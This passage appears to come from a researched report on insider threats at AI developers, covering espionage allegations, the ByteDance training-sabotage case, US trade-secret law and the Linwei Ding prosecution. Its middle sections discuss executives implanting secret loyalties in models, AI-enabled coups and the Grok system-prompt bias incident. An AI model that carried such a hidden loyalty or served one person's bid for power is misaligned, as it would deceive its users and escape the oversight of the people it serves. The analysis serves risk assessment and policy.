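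At the same hearing he conceded for the first time that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) adds that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after learning that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres. By his own dates, the relationship continued for at least six months after Nvidia cut off Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025.

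On 6 December, CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* (2026) revealed a new investigation of Huang, separate from an existing one into exports of AI technology to China. The FBI is looking into possible violations of two laws, either of which a person can break without stealing a secret. The Foreign Agents Registration Act generally requires people who work for foreign interests in the United States to register, and Section 951 makes it a crime to act there as a foreign government's agent without notifying the authorities. Prosecutors had not charged her with any crime as of 7 December, and China's foreign ministry calls the claim that she was a foreign agent "baseless" (Stanciuc, *Alice Huang under DOJ foreign-agent investigation, CBS reports*, 2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors had no evidence to charge Jensen Huang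 or anyone at Nvidia (Inquisitr, *Alice Huang*, 2026).

Jensen Huang has admitted the relationship and his failure to disclose it, but the claim that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence still rests mainly on anonymous officials. *U.S. Tracked Alice Huang’s Contacts with China Spy Agency* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that her contacts with an MSS officer began in spring 2025 and lasted until autumn 2026. Scribner relays the same newspaper's report that the ministry recruited her to learn about Jensen Huang and to influence his views on selling chips to Chinese companies. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has said on the record that US agencies picked up communications involving her, but this does not show what she was doing. It is still unclear whether she obtained any information from Jensen Huang or gave any to Beijing.

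The reported dates also complicate the honey trap story because, if they are right, the relationship began several months before her first known contact with the MSS officer. She may have had earlier contacts that the Americans missed, or Chinese intelligence may have approached her because she was already in the relationship.

Jensen Huang's secret relationship with an executive at a major customer was obvious material for blackmail until he admitted to it, though there is no public allegation that anyone blackmailed him. He had first described the relationship as normal dealings with a customer, according to The New York Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026). A bribe would have been useless against somebody so rich. The usual safeguards also depend on managers noticing a problem and acting on it, which is harder when the problem involves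 the chief executive. The heads of frontier developers are about as rich and as hard for their subordinates to question.

### Suspicion by origin

When an interviewer asked CIA director John Ratcliffe about links between Alice Huang and China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), he replied that Chinese law requires "any Chinese national" to share information with the country's intelligence services. In *No, New York Times*, the legal scholar Donald Clarke (2026) objects to press reports that treated this reply as confirming the links. By that logic, he points out, Ratcliffe had confirmed that all Chinese nationals have ties to Chinese intelligence. Clarke adds that China's National Intelligence Law is widely misunderstood.

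Suspicion this broad would cover a large part of the field. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent took their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born, but US developers clearly could not exclude foreign-born researchers without losing much of their talent.

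The US government has already tried a campaign focused on one country, the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review reported that it had counted 148 defendants in 77 cases. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Some of those not convicted were alleged hackers in China who were never likely to appear in court, and some cases were still open. But only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and many concerned academics who had allegedly failed to declare Chinese funding or positions.

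Several of those academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021 after a jury could not agree on a verdict. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had seen no sign of bias in the department's decisions. But he said that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful impression that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard.

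The initiative also frightened people who had not been accused. In a survey of about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, published in 2023, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

Suspecting staff of disloyalty can drive them to work for a foreign state. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 after the FBI accused him of being a communist. The government kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the country's missile development. There was never good public evidence that he had spied. An AI researcher whose employer quietly shut them out of important work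 because of their birthplace would have a real grievance, and a foreign recruiter could offer them sympathy as well as a job.

Foreign services do pay attention to origin, however. Xu, the officer in the GE case, also directed Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago who sent background reports on eight possible recruits. All eight were born in China or Taiwan, and most had worked for American defence contractors. A jury convicted Ji in 2022 of acting as an agent of China. Some Chinese-born staff probably do face extra risk, and it would be wrong to tell them otherwise.

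That risk is weak evidence that any particular person will betray their employer. Even if one in 1,000 members of some group did so each year, a very high rate compared with those in the espionage databases, the other 999 would not. Chinese intelligence also recruits people with no family connection to China, whom a company would miss if it watched only its Chinese-born staff. For example, Kevin Mallory, an American former CIA officer who was behind on his mortgage, sold secrets to Chinese intelligence after being approached on LinkedIn in 2017.

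### Protecting people who are targeted

A better response is to treat staff with relatives abroad as possible victims who may need help. A developer could explain what an approach looks like, pay for a lawyer who represents the employee, and promise that anyone who reports a threat will keep their job. It could offer the same help to all staff, because a foreign state can also use a secret or an undeclared gift to compromise an employee with no relatives abroad.

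The GE case shows why leniency can be worthwhile. The engineer had gone to Nanjing without telling his employer and had taken company files with him. Prosecutors used him as a witness and did not charge him, and his cooperation led to Xu's conviction. If he had expected prison whatever he did, he would have had much less reason to help.

Immigration rules can discourage foreign employees from reporting threats. An employee on the common H-1B work visa usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. Someone threatened by a foreign government might reasonably fear that reporting it will lead to dismissal and having to return to that country. A confidential reporting channel would not remove that fear unless the company also promised to keep sponsoring the visa.

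No company can guarantee the safety of an employee's parents abroad. Diplomats can protest and the press can publicise a case, but either could make things worse for the family. A developer has more control over what a threatened employee could steal. If no employee can copy the model weights without help, one who is threatened can truthfully say that they are unable to comply, and a foreign service that knows this has less reason to threaten them.

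## When do grievance, ego and ambition turn people against their company?

Nearly everyone feels badly treated at work at some point. Most complain, put up with it or leave, but a few retaliate. Revenge or disgruntlement played a part for more than a third of the volunteers in Fischer's espionage data. Psychologists have tried to explain how people who retaliate differ from those who don't.

### The critical path

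*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015), an article in a CIA journal, describes how troubled employees become dangerous. Shaw, a clinical psychologist, and Sellers drew on studies and case histories of spies, leakers, saboteurs and people who attacked their colleagues. They concluded that four things tend to build up, in roughly this order: personal predispositions, stressors, concerning behaviour and a poor response from the employer. Very few employees reach the end of this path, and even those who do can turn back with support or a well-handled intervention.

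Predispositions are what people bring to the job, including medical or psychiatric conditions that affect judgement, difficulty getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, and ties to people with competing interests. In one study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had problems with alcohol. Shaw and Sellers stress that only a small minority of people with these predispositions harm their employer, and only after further pressure.

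That pressure comes from stressors, such as a bereavement, a debt or a poor performance review. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying during the three years his wife was dying of cancer, soon after his mother's sudden death. In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 78 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 per cent had one before they handed over restricted information.

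Colleagues can see concerning behaviour, such as arguments, absences, security violations or unreported foreign travel. In research on insider attacks on computer systems, 80 per cent of offenders had already come to their employer's attention through such behaviour. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, had hacked into his supervisor's computer.

The employer's response can then be too weak or too harsh. Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified files in 2010, had already had a violent outburst and been demoted. The Army planned to discharge her and took away her weapon, but left her with access to classified systems. At the other extreme, a company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' messages, and several years later he hacked it. He said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and angrily.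 Shaw and Sellers also cite research in which dismissed employees committed more than 80 per cent of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems. A dismissed employee is no longer an insider, strictly speaking, but still knows how the systems work.

### How well the path predicts

These percentages describe people who did harm. To use them for prediction, an employer would need to know how common the same experiences are among loyal staff. Suppose 60 per cent of loyal employees have a bad experience at work over a comparable period, against 92 per cent of those who did harm. Someone with such an experience would then be only about 1.5 times as likely to do harm as the average employee (92 divided by 60). If the average risk is one in 100,000, theirs would be about 1.5 in 100,000.

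Dismissal would be a much better predictor of sabotage. If dismissed staff are 5 per cent of everyone who has had access but commit 80 per cent of the sabotage, their risk is 16 times the average. If the average risk is one in 100,000, theirs is 16 in 100,000, or one in 6,250, so nearly all dismissed staff would be harmless.

Hindsight also makes the path look clearer than it was. Shaw and Sellers count it as a warning sign that Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, reportedly left an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis. But loyal officials also leave meetings early, and her employer was giving her awards at the time. Shaw and Sellers accept that the science of judging these risks "remains in its infancy" and that nobody has shown it can reliably predict who will act. They offer the path mainly as a way to assess employees who have already caused concern. Shaw has since added "crime scripts",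 the patterns of activity that accompany an insider's act, to the path in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for current personnel security*.

The claim that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts" is harder to accept. It is close to circular, because investigators can find some predisposition in almost anyone's past. It also fits poorly with people who act on a considered belief, as Daniel Ellsberg did when he leaked the Pentagon Papers. The path also relies on people showing some sign of trouble before they act, so it will miss anyone who stays calm and polite throughout.

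### Thieves who do not seem unhappy

*Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* (Whitty, 2018) examined 99 insider attacks in the United Kingdom through interviews with investigators, managers and colleagues who had known the insider. Disgruntled employees were only one type of attacker. Others included show-offs, addicts and career criminals, and the attackers followed several routes to their attacks.

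A later study focused on intellectual property theft, the crime most similar to stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. In *The prince of insiders*, Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues (2024) collected court documents on 86 cases between 1985 and 2020, nearly all from the United States. They wanted to know whether the thieves were unusually Machiavellian, meaning cynical, charming and willing to manipulate others for gain. They could not interview the thieves, so they gave ChatGPT-4 quotations from the documents and asked it to score each person on a standard questionnaire.

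Only 29 of the 86 cases had enough usable quotations. The average score was 3.82, compared with 3.35 in the general population, so the average thief scored in roughly the top quarter. Whitty and colleagues conclude that these insiders may come across as charming star employees rather than disgruntled ones.

That conclusion goes well beyond the data. The general population's scores are self-reported, whereas a language model scored the thieves from their statements, often as quoted by the other side in a case about deception. The prompt also explained the context, which could have biased the model towards finding manipulation. The model did not score a comparison group of honest employees. Whitty and colleagues did not measure job performance, so "star employee" is an inference. They also acknowledge that they did not examine stressors, so many of the thieves may have had a grievance as well.

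In the more useful second half of the study, Whitty and colleagues recorded the order of events in each case and tested which events followed one another more often than chance would predict. A search for another job, for example, often came before an approach to a competitor, while trips abroad came both before and after such approaches. Each of these links rests on few cases, commonly three to six, but overall the study found several overlapping sequences, some of which returned to earlier steps. Many thieves stayed at the company and stole again, and a few had joined in order to steal, so an employer that watched only for resentful resignations would have missed both groups.

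The disagreement with Shaw and Sellers may be smaller than it looks, because the two sets of researchers studied different acts. Sabotage usually achieves nothing except harm to the employer, so it makes sense that angry people commit it. Secrets are valuable, so an ambitious person can want to steal them without any ill feeling towards the company. If this is right, an AI developer should worry about grievance mainly as a motive for sabotage and leaks, and about ambition mainly as a motive for theft.

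### Grievances at AI companies

AI developers have some unusual sources of grievance, the most obvious of which is computing power. Researchers need chips to test large ideas, and each company has a limited supply, so giving more to one team often means giving less to another. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had struggled to get enough. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share.

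Lack of credit is another source of grievance. Academic researchers are used to publishing their discoveries under their own names, but frontier developers now keep many of their best methods secret. Someone who discovers a valuable method depends on managers to recognise it, and may never be able to prove to outsiders that the idea was theirs. Promotion also matters more than at most companies, because a higher grade can bring shares worth millions of dollars.

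Broken promises can turn a whole workforce against its leaders. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of former employees who refused to promise never to criticise the company. Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company dropped the terms.

Nearly all the known responses to such disputes have been open and lawful. Leike took a job at Anthropic, and the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 published a letter. The critical path suggests that the danger would come from someone who was already vulnerable, had started to break rules and had a manager who ignored the problem or humiliated them, and such a person could damage a training run within an afternoon.

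### The ByteDance case

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed Keyu Tian, a Peking University student interning on its advertising technology team. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the company confirmed the dismissal in October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. It did not name him but said he had "maliciously interfered" with the training of a model for a research project.

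ByteDance alleged that Tian, a former intern, tampered with its code because Tian was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance said the tampering took place in June and July and did not affect official projects or other parts of the business. Rumours put the losses at tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance called "seriously exaggerated", according to Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project*. The company then sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology.

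Tian's account has changed, if people inside ByteDance are right. They told 凤凰网 (*被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*, 2026) that he at first repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. They said this was why the company went to court instead of leaving the matter to his university.

In October 2026 Tian gave his own version on a podcast, which 虎嗅网 summarises in *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026). He admits stopping another intern's programs, but says the intern had taken other people's computing resources and then begun shutting down their work, choosing quiet colleagues who would not fight back. Tian says he and others complained to their team leader and nothing happened. He says he then interfered with the intern's work about five times over ten days to free the resources for others, and never touched anyone else's experiments. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*,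 quotes him as saying that he owes the company an apology and accepts the damages, but is not the villain the rumours describe.

Several former colleagues reject this. On the day the podcast appeared, a web page went online with statements from five named people, who say the sabotage ran from March 2024 to the end of July. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports their claim that it disrupted two projects for four months, including a video-generation project of strategic importance to ByteDance. The reporters confirmed that some of the named people had worked at the company, which makes their account more credible but does not prove it.

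凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that a Beijing court ruled on part of the dispute and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and forfeit all his internship wages. The payment is one sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. By then Tian had raised almost $30 million for an AI start-up that investors valued at $200 million.

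Nobody in this case says that money or a foreign government was involved. ByteDance describes a grievance about resources and Tian describes one about a colleague, but both were about who got to use the chips. If Tian did complain and his team leader did nothing, that is the weak response Shaw and Sellers warn about. Retaliation against one bullying intern explains very little of what Tian did if his former colleagues have the dates right.

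Tian also looked very successful. He was first author of a paper that won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, less than two weeks after the court accepted the lawsuit. A manager looking for a resentful employee who was visibly failing would probably not have picked him out.

### Executives and the wish for power

An executive may be able to change the company controls that an intern would have to evade. For someone at the top, ego can also take the form of a wish for power, which the company's own models might one day help them gain.

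Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think executives at frontier developers could face "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to interfere with their most capable systems. They expect the pressure and temptation to be strongest during a sudden jump in AI abilities, for example if models begin to improve themselves. A chief executive might give a model a secret loyalty, then use it to influence public debate and government policy, or to run agents that serve the executive's private interests.

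Senior leaders face weaker checks than other staff. Banerjee and Aarne point out that these leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might expose them. Junior researchers are also a risk, because they work directly on training and attract less attention than executives.

Banerjee and Aarne do not expect ordinary criminals to tamper with a model so that it secretly serves them, because this would earn much less than stealing the weights or demanding a ransom. Power, belief and grievance are therefore more plausible motives than money. Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely to try this kind of tampering, and foreign states more likely. They think current models can't yet scheme for a hidden master in a sophisticated way, though this could change soon.

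The blood-testing company Theranos, the energy company Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests have been cited as precedents for power without accountability. They are only loosely comparable, because the executives deceived investors, customers or regulators to make their companies look better than they were, and none of them tried to take over a government. But the cases show that a large company can keep a serious deception going for years.

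The bigger fear is that AI could help a few people seize control of a country, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will keep the state running. Those people can refuse, and that risk discourages many attempts. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns of systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive use of the most powerful capabilities.

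AI might tempt an executive of ordinary ambition into a plan they would never otherwise have considered, because fewer people would be in a position to expose it. Suppose a plan needs 50 helpers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. If AI cuts the number of human helpers to five, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent.

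### What OpenAI's founders feared

OpenAI's founders worried about this long before anyone could have done it. Emails made public in 2024 through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company show that they worried about their competitors and each other.

In February 2016 Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him extreme stress because he thought its philosophy was to have one mind rule the world. In September 2017, during the founders' negotiations over a new for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but Sutskever thought the negotiation had shown how much it mattered to him. Sutskever argued that if they all feared that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an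 "AGI dictatorship", they should not build a company that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

In the same letter, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit. Earlier that month, Musk had written that he would control the company at first but expected this to change quickly as the board grew.

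These emails are evidence that the founders were afraid, but not that they were plotting. They wrote them during a hard negotiation in which everyone wanted a say in the new company, and each side later published the ones that suited its case. The emails also show how ambition could feel like duty. A founder who believes that a rival would misuse AGI has an unselfish reason to want control of it, and a rival who believes the same about the founder has the same reason. Ego and ideology are then very difficult to tell apart, perhaps even for the founders themselves.

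### Why ambition rarely goes this far

Most people who found large companies are ambitious, and almost none of them try to overthrow a government. They can usually get more money and influence lawfully. The head of a leading AI developer is already rich and able to speak to presidents, so they would lose a great deal if they tried to seize power and failed.

The risk is hard to estimate from history. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. But they counted only attempts by soldiers and others inside the state, so their figures can't be used to calculate a rate for company executives. The closest precedent may be the East India Company, which used its own soldiers to take control of Bengal after 1757, far from any government that could easily restrain it.

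To build a secret loyalty into a model today, an executive would probably need help from several engineers who understood what they were doing. Staff at AI companies are used to arguing with their leaders, and any of these engineers could go to the board or the press. But the need for helpers doesn't fully protect a company, because people will go along with a lot if the order comes from above and seems to protect their jobs. Volkswagen sold cars with software that cheated on emissions tests in the United States from 2009 to 2015, even though engineers had to write the software and managers had to approve it.

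Employees may sometimes bias a model in favour of their company's owner without being ordered to. In February 2025, users of Grok, xAI's widely used chatbot, discovered that its instructions included one to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without approval, thinking it would help, and the company reversed it. The bias was in written instructions that users could uncover, not in the model's weights, so it was not a secret loyalty in the full sense.

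Small abuses like this are much more likely than a coup. An executive who wanted a model to give slightly worse advice to a competitor, or to describe a politician a little more favorably, would need only one or two engineers to cooperate, and might not think of it as a betrayal.

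## What penalties do insiders face, and how have they worked in practice?

A developer can fire a dishonest employee the day it catches them, but sending one to prison usually takes years. A developer that sues can get a court order within weeks barring the thief from using its secrets, if the judge agrees. All of these penalties depend on someone noticing the theft.

### What an employer can do

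Dismissal, with its loss of salary and unvested equity, does little to deter someone who has already decided to leave. xAI says it discovered Xuechen Li's copying after he had resigned. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, resigned three days before the company discovered most of what he had taken.

Employment contracts also give a company grounds to sue. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) in the Ding case lists the promises Google requires from every employee. Employees must hold confidential information "in strict confidence", use it only for Google's benefit, keep no copies after they leave and take no outside work that conflicts with Google's business. An employee who keeps copies after leaving has broken the contract even if nobody else sees them.

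The Defend Trade Secrets Act adds stronger remedies. A court can forbid a thief from using or disclosing a secret, and in extraordinary cases it can have the files seized before the thief hears of the lawsuit. It can also award compensation, plus up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. A company can't collect the extra sum from an employee if it failed to tell them about the act's protection for whistleblowers. Court orders can come quickly, as when a judge restrained Li about three weeks after xAI says it discovered the copying.

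Injunctions are better at stopping people from using copied files than from using what they remember. The act does not let a judge stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know, and California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters, enforces almost no noncompete agreements. A judge can order an engineer not to use a secret training method, but it is difficult to check whether the engineer obeys.

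Damages can bankrupt even a rich employee. Anthony Levandowski helped run Google's self-driving car project before he left in 2016 and went to Uber. Arbitrators later ordered him to pay Google $179 million, largely for breaking his obligations to the company while setting up a competing business, and he filed for bankruptcy in March 2020. Getting money from a foreign state that ends up with a secret is much harder. Feith, in *The First “State Sponsor of Mass IP Theft”*, explains that American law does not hold a foreign government liable for such thefts by other people, and that sovereign immunity protects China's government in American courts even where liability can be shown.

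### Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage

The two main federal crimes come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. They cover the same acts but require different intentions.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly taking, copying, passing on or receiving a trade secret without permission | The same |
| Intention | To benefit someone other than the owner economically, while intending or knowing that this will injure the owner | Intending or knowing that the act will benefit a foreign government, its agent or a body it controls |
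| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service sold, or meant for sale, across state or national borders | None |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Usual maximum fine per count for a person | $250,000 | $5 million |

An attempt or a conspiracy carries the same maximum sentence as the completed crime. Ding asked the court to dismiss the economic espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, ruling that the law doesn't require such involvement, Courthouse News reported.

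Unreleased model weights should easily count as a trade secret. They are valuable because competitors don't have them, and customers who use a model through a website never see them. The developer must still have taken reasonable measures to protect them, so very lax security could weaken a prosecution. Weights the developer has published are no longer secret.

Algorithmic secrets can qualify too, but they are harder to prove. A method loses its protection once it is generally known, and a competitor may discover it independently or read about it in a paper. Prosecutors have to show exactly what was still secret when the insider took it. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a defence expert at Ding's trial testified that the documents would not let anyone replicate Google's technology, while a computer scientist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology testified for the prosecution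 that they were extremely valuable.

These laws fit a thief who wants money better than one who acts on a belief. An employee who copied a model only to save it from deletion might not intend to benefit anyone economically. Someone who published weights for the good of humanity would give free technology to companies and foreign governments, so prosecutors could try either charge. No court appears to have decided such a case.

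Sabotage and misuse fall under other laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows up to 10 years in prison for deliberately damaging a computer system without authorisation, if the harm is serious enough. It is less useful against insiders who misuse their access. In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police officer who had searched a licence plate database in exchange for money, because he was entitled to use the database. A researcher who used an unreleased model for a forbidden purpose might have the same defence, though they could still be guilty of any crime they used the model to commit.

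Britain has no general crime of stealing a trade secret. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a court held that a student who got hold of an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it, because information is not property under the law of theft. A British developer would therefore usually sue. If a foreign power is involved, the National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years in prison. The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets covers civil remedies and leaves criminal penalties to member states. In Germany the maximum is normally three years in prison, or five in serious cases, such as when the thief knows someone will use the secret abroad.

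### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that helps its data centres run AI programs efficiently. The jury found that he stole secrets about the computers that train and run large models, including the design of Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. He did not take model weights.

Accounts of how much Ding copied differ because some count all the pages and others only those containing the trade secrets in the charges. The government said he copied 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that more than 2,000 pages contained the trade secrets.

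According to the indictment, Ding began uploading files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. Google had a system for detecting data leaks and kept records of file transfers, but it did not notice the uploads. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files, and Google detected these uploads within six days. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads.

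Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and on 26 December he resigned. On about 29 December Google learned that he had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own start-up. Google cut off his access, searched its records and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

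### What the evidence showed about his motive

Prosecutors told the jury that greed drove Ding. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed him about an offer to become its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 Ding had founded Zhisuan, a Shanghai company that planned to make software for training large AI models. He later gave up a 7 per cent stake in return for investment. According to one Zhisuan document, the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform and adapt it to China.

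Ambition may also have mattered. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that Ding told investors he was one of only 10 people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. An FBI agent testified that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had named as a reference. The first upload came about three weeks before the emails from Rongshu, so the job offer may not have prompted the copying.

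His lawyers described him as an ordinary Silicon Valley engineer who was preparing to start a business. They said the files were personal notes to help him remember his work, according to The Wire China, which adds that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anybody. The jury rejected the defence on the theft charges. It did not have to decide whether money or ambition motivated him, since either could be consistent with an intent to benefit himself.

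The evidence of loyalty to China was weaker. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that his product would help China match the computing power available internationally. A Zhisuan memo from that December listed government agencies and universities as possible customers. An entrepreneur looking for grants and contracts might say the same things without much loyalty to China.

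### The verdict and the August 2026 ruling

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

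Chhabria had doubted the espionage charges for some time. At a hearing in June, he told prosecutors that they had presented Ding's theft as taking place between May 2022 and April 2023. Their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan from the start, and that his download of the same files to a personal computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria did not think they had told the jury that the download was itself a theft.

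On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that by late 2023 Ding merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". There was no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that he meant to give officials any secrets. Law360 reports that Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

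The ruling makes it harder to convict someone of economic espionage if they thought of a government customer only after stealing the secrets. Prosecutors can still charge an insider who goes on to deliver the secrets, because the delivery is a separate act. They could probably have avoided part of the problem in this case by charging the December download clearly.

### The sentence and the appeals

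On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000.

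The term is less than a tenth of the maximum for a single count of theft. Federal sentencing guidelines for this crime depend heavily on the financial loss the defendant caused or intended. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). They pointed to the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his start-up going. An insider who gave a frontier model to a buyer able to run it could expect a much longer sentence.

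It may also matter that the sentence was a day short of a year. If the sentence for a theft offence is at least a year, immigration law can treat the offence as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation very hard to avoid. It is unclear whether that was Chhabria's reason.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can appeal the acquittal, but there appears to be no public report that they had done so by early December 2026.

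### Sanctions on the investors

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) identifies one of the four as the investment firm behind MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The other three are connected to that firm.

The government used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreign people and organisations that knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. It first used the law only in February 2026, against a Russian businessman and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The official listing for one of the MiraclePlus funds, reproduced in Mr.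 Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), blocks its property and prohibits all transactions with it except imports of goods.

Sanctions can affect people whom American prosecutors can't easily bring to court, and the government can impose them without first proving a crime to a jury. They could make investors more careful about a founder who boasts of a former employer's technology. A foreign intelligence service, or a fund that needs no American money or customers, would have less to fear. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China strongly opposed the sanctions.

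### Sentences in other technology cases

Ding's sentence was short, but not uniquely so.

| Defendant | Technology | Convicted of | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter Liew (2014) | DuPont's method of making white pigment | Economic espionage, trade secret theft, tax fraud and other crimes | 15 years |
| Chenguang Gong | Systems for detecting and tracking missiles | One count of trade secret theft | 46 months |
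| Hao Zhang (2020) | Filters for mobile phone signals | Economic espionage and trade secret theft | 18 months |
| Anthony Levandowski (2020) | Google's self-driving cars | One count of trade secret theft | 18 months |
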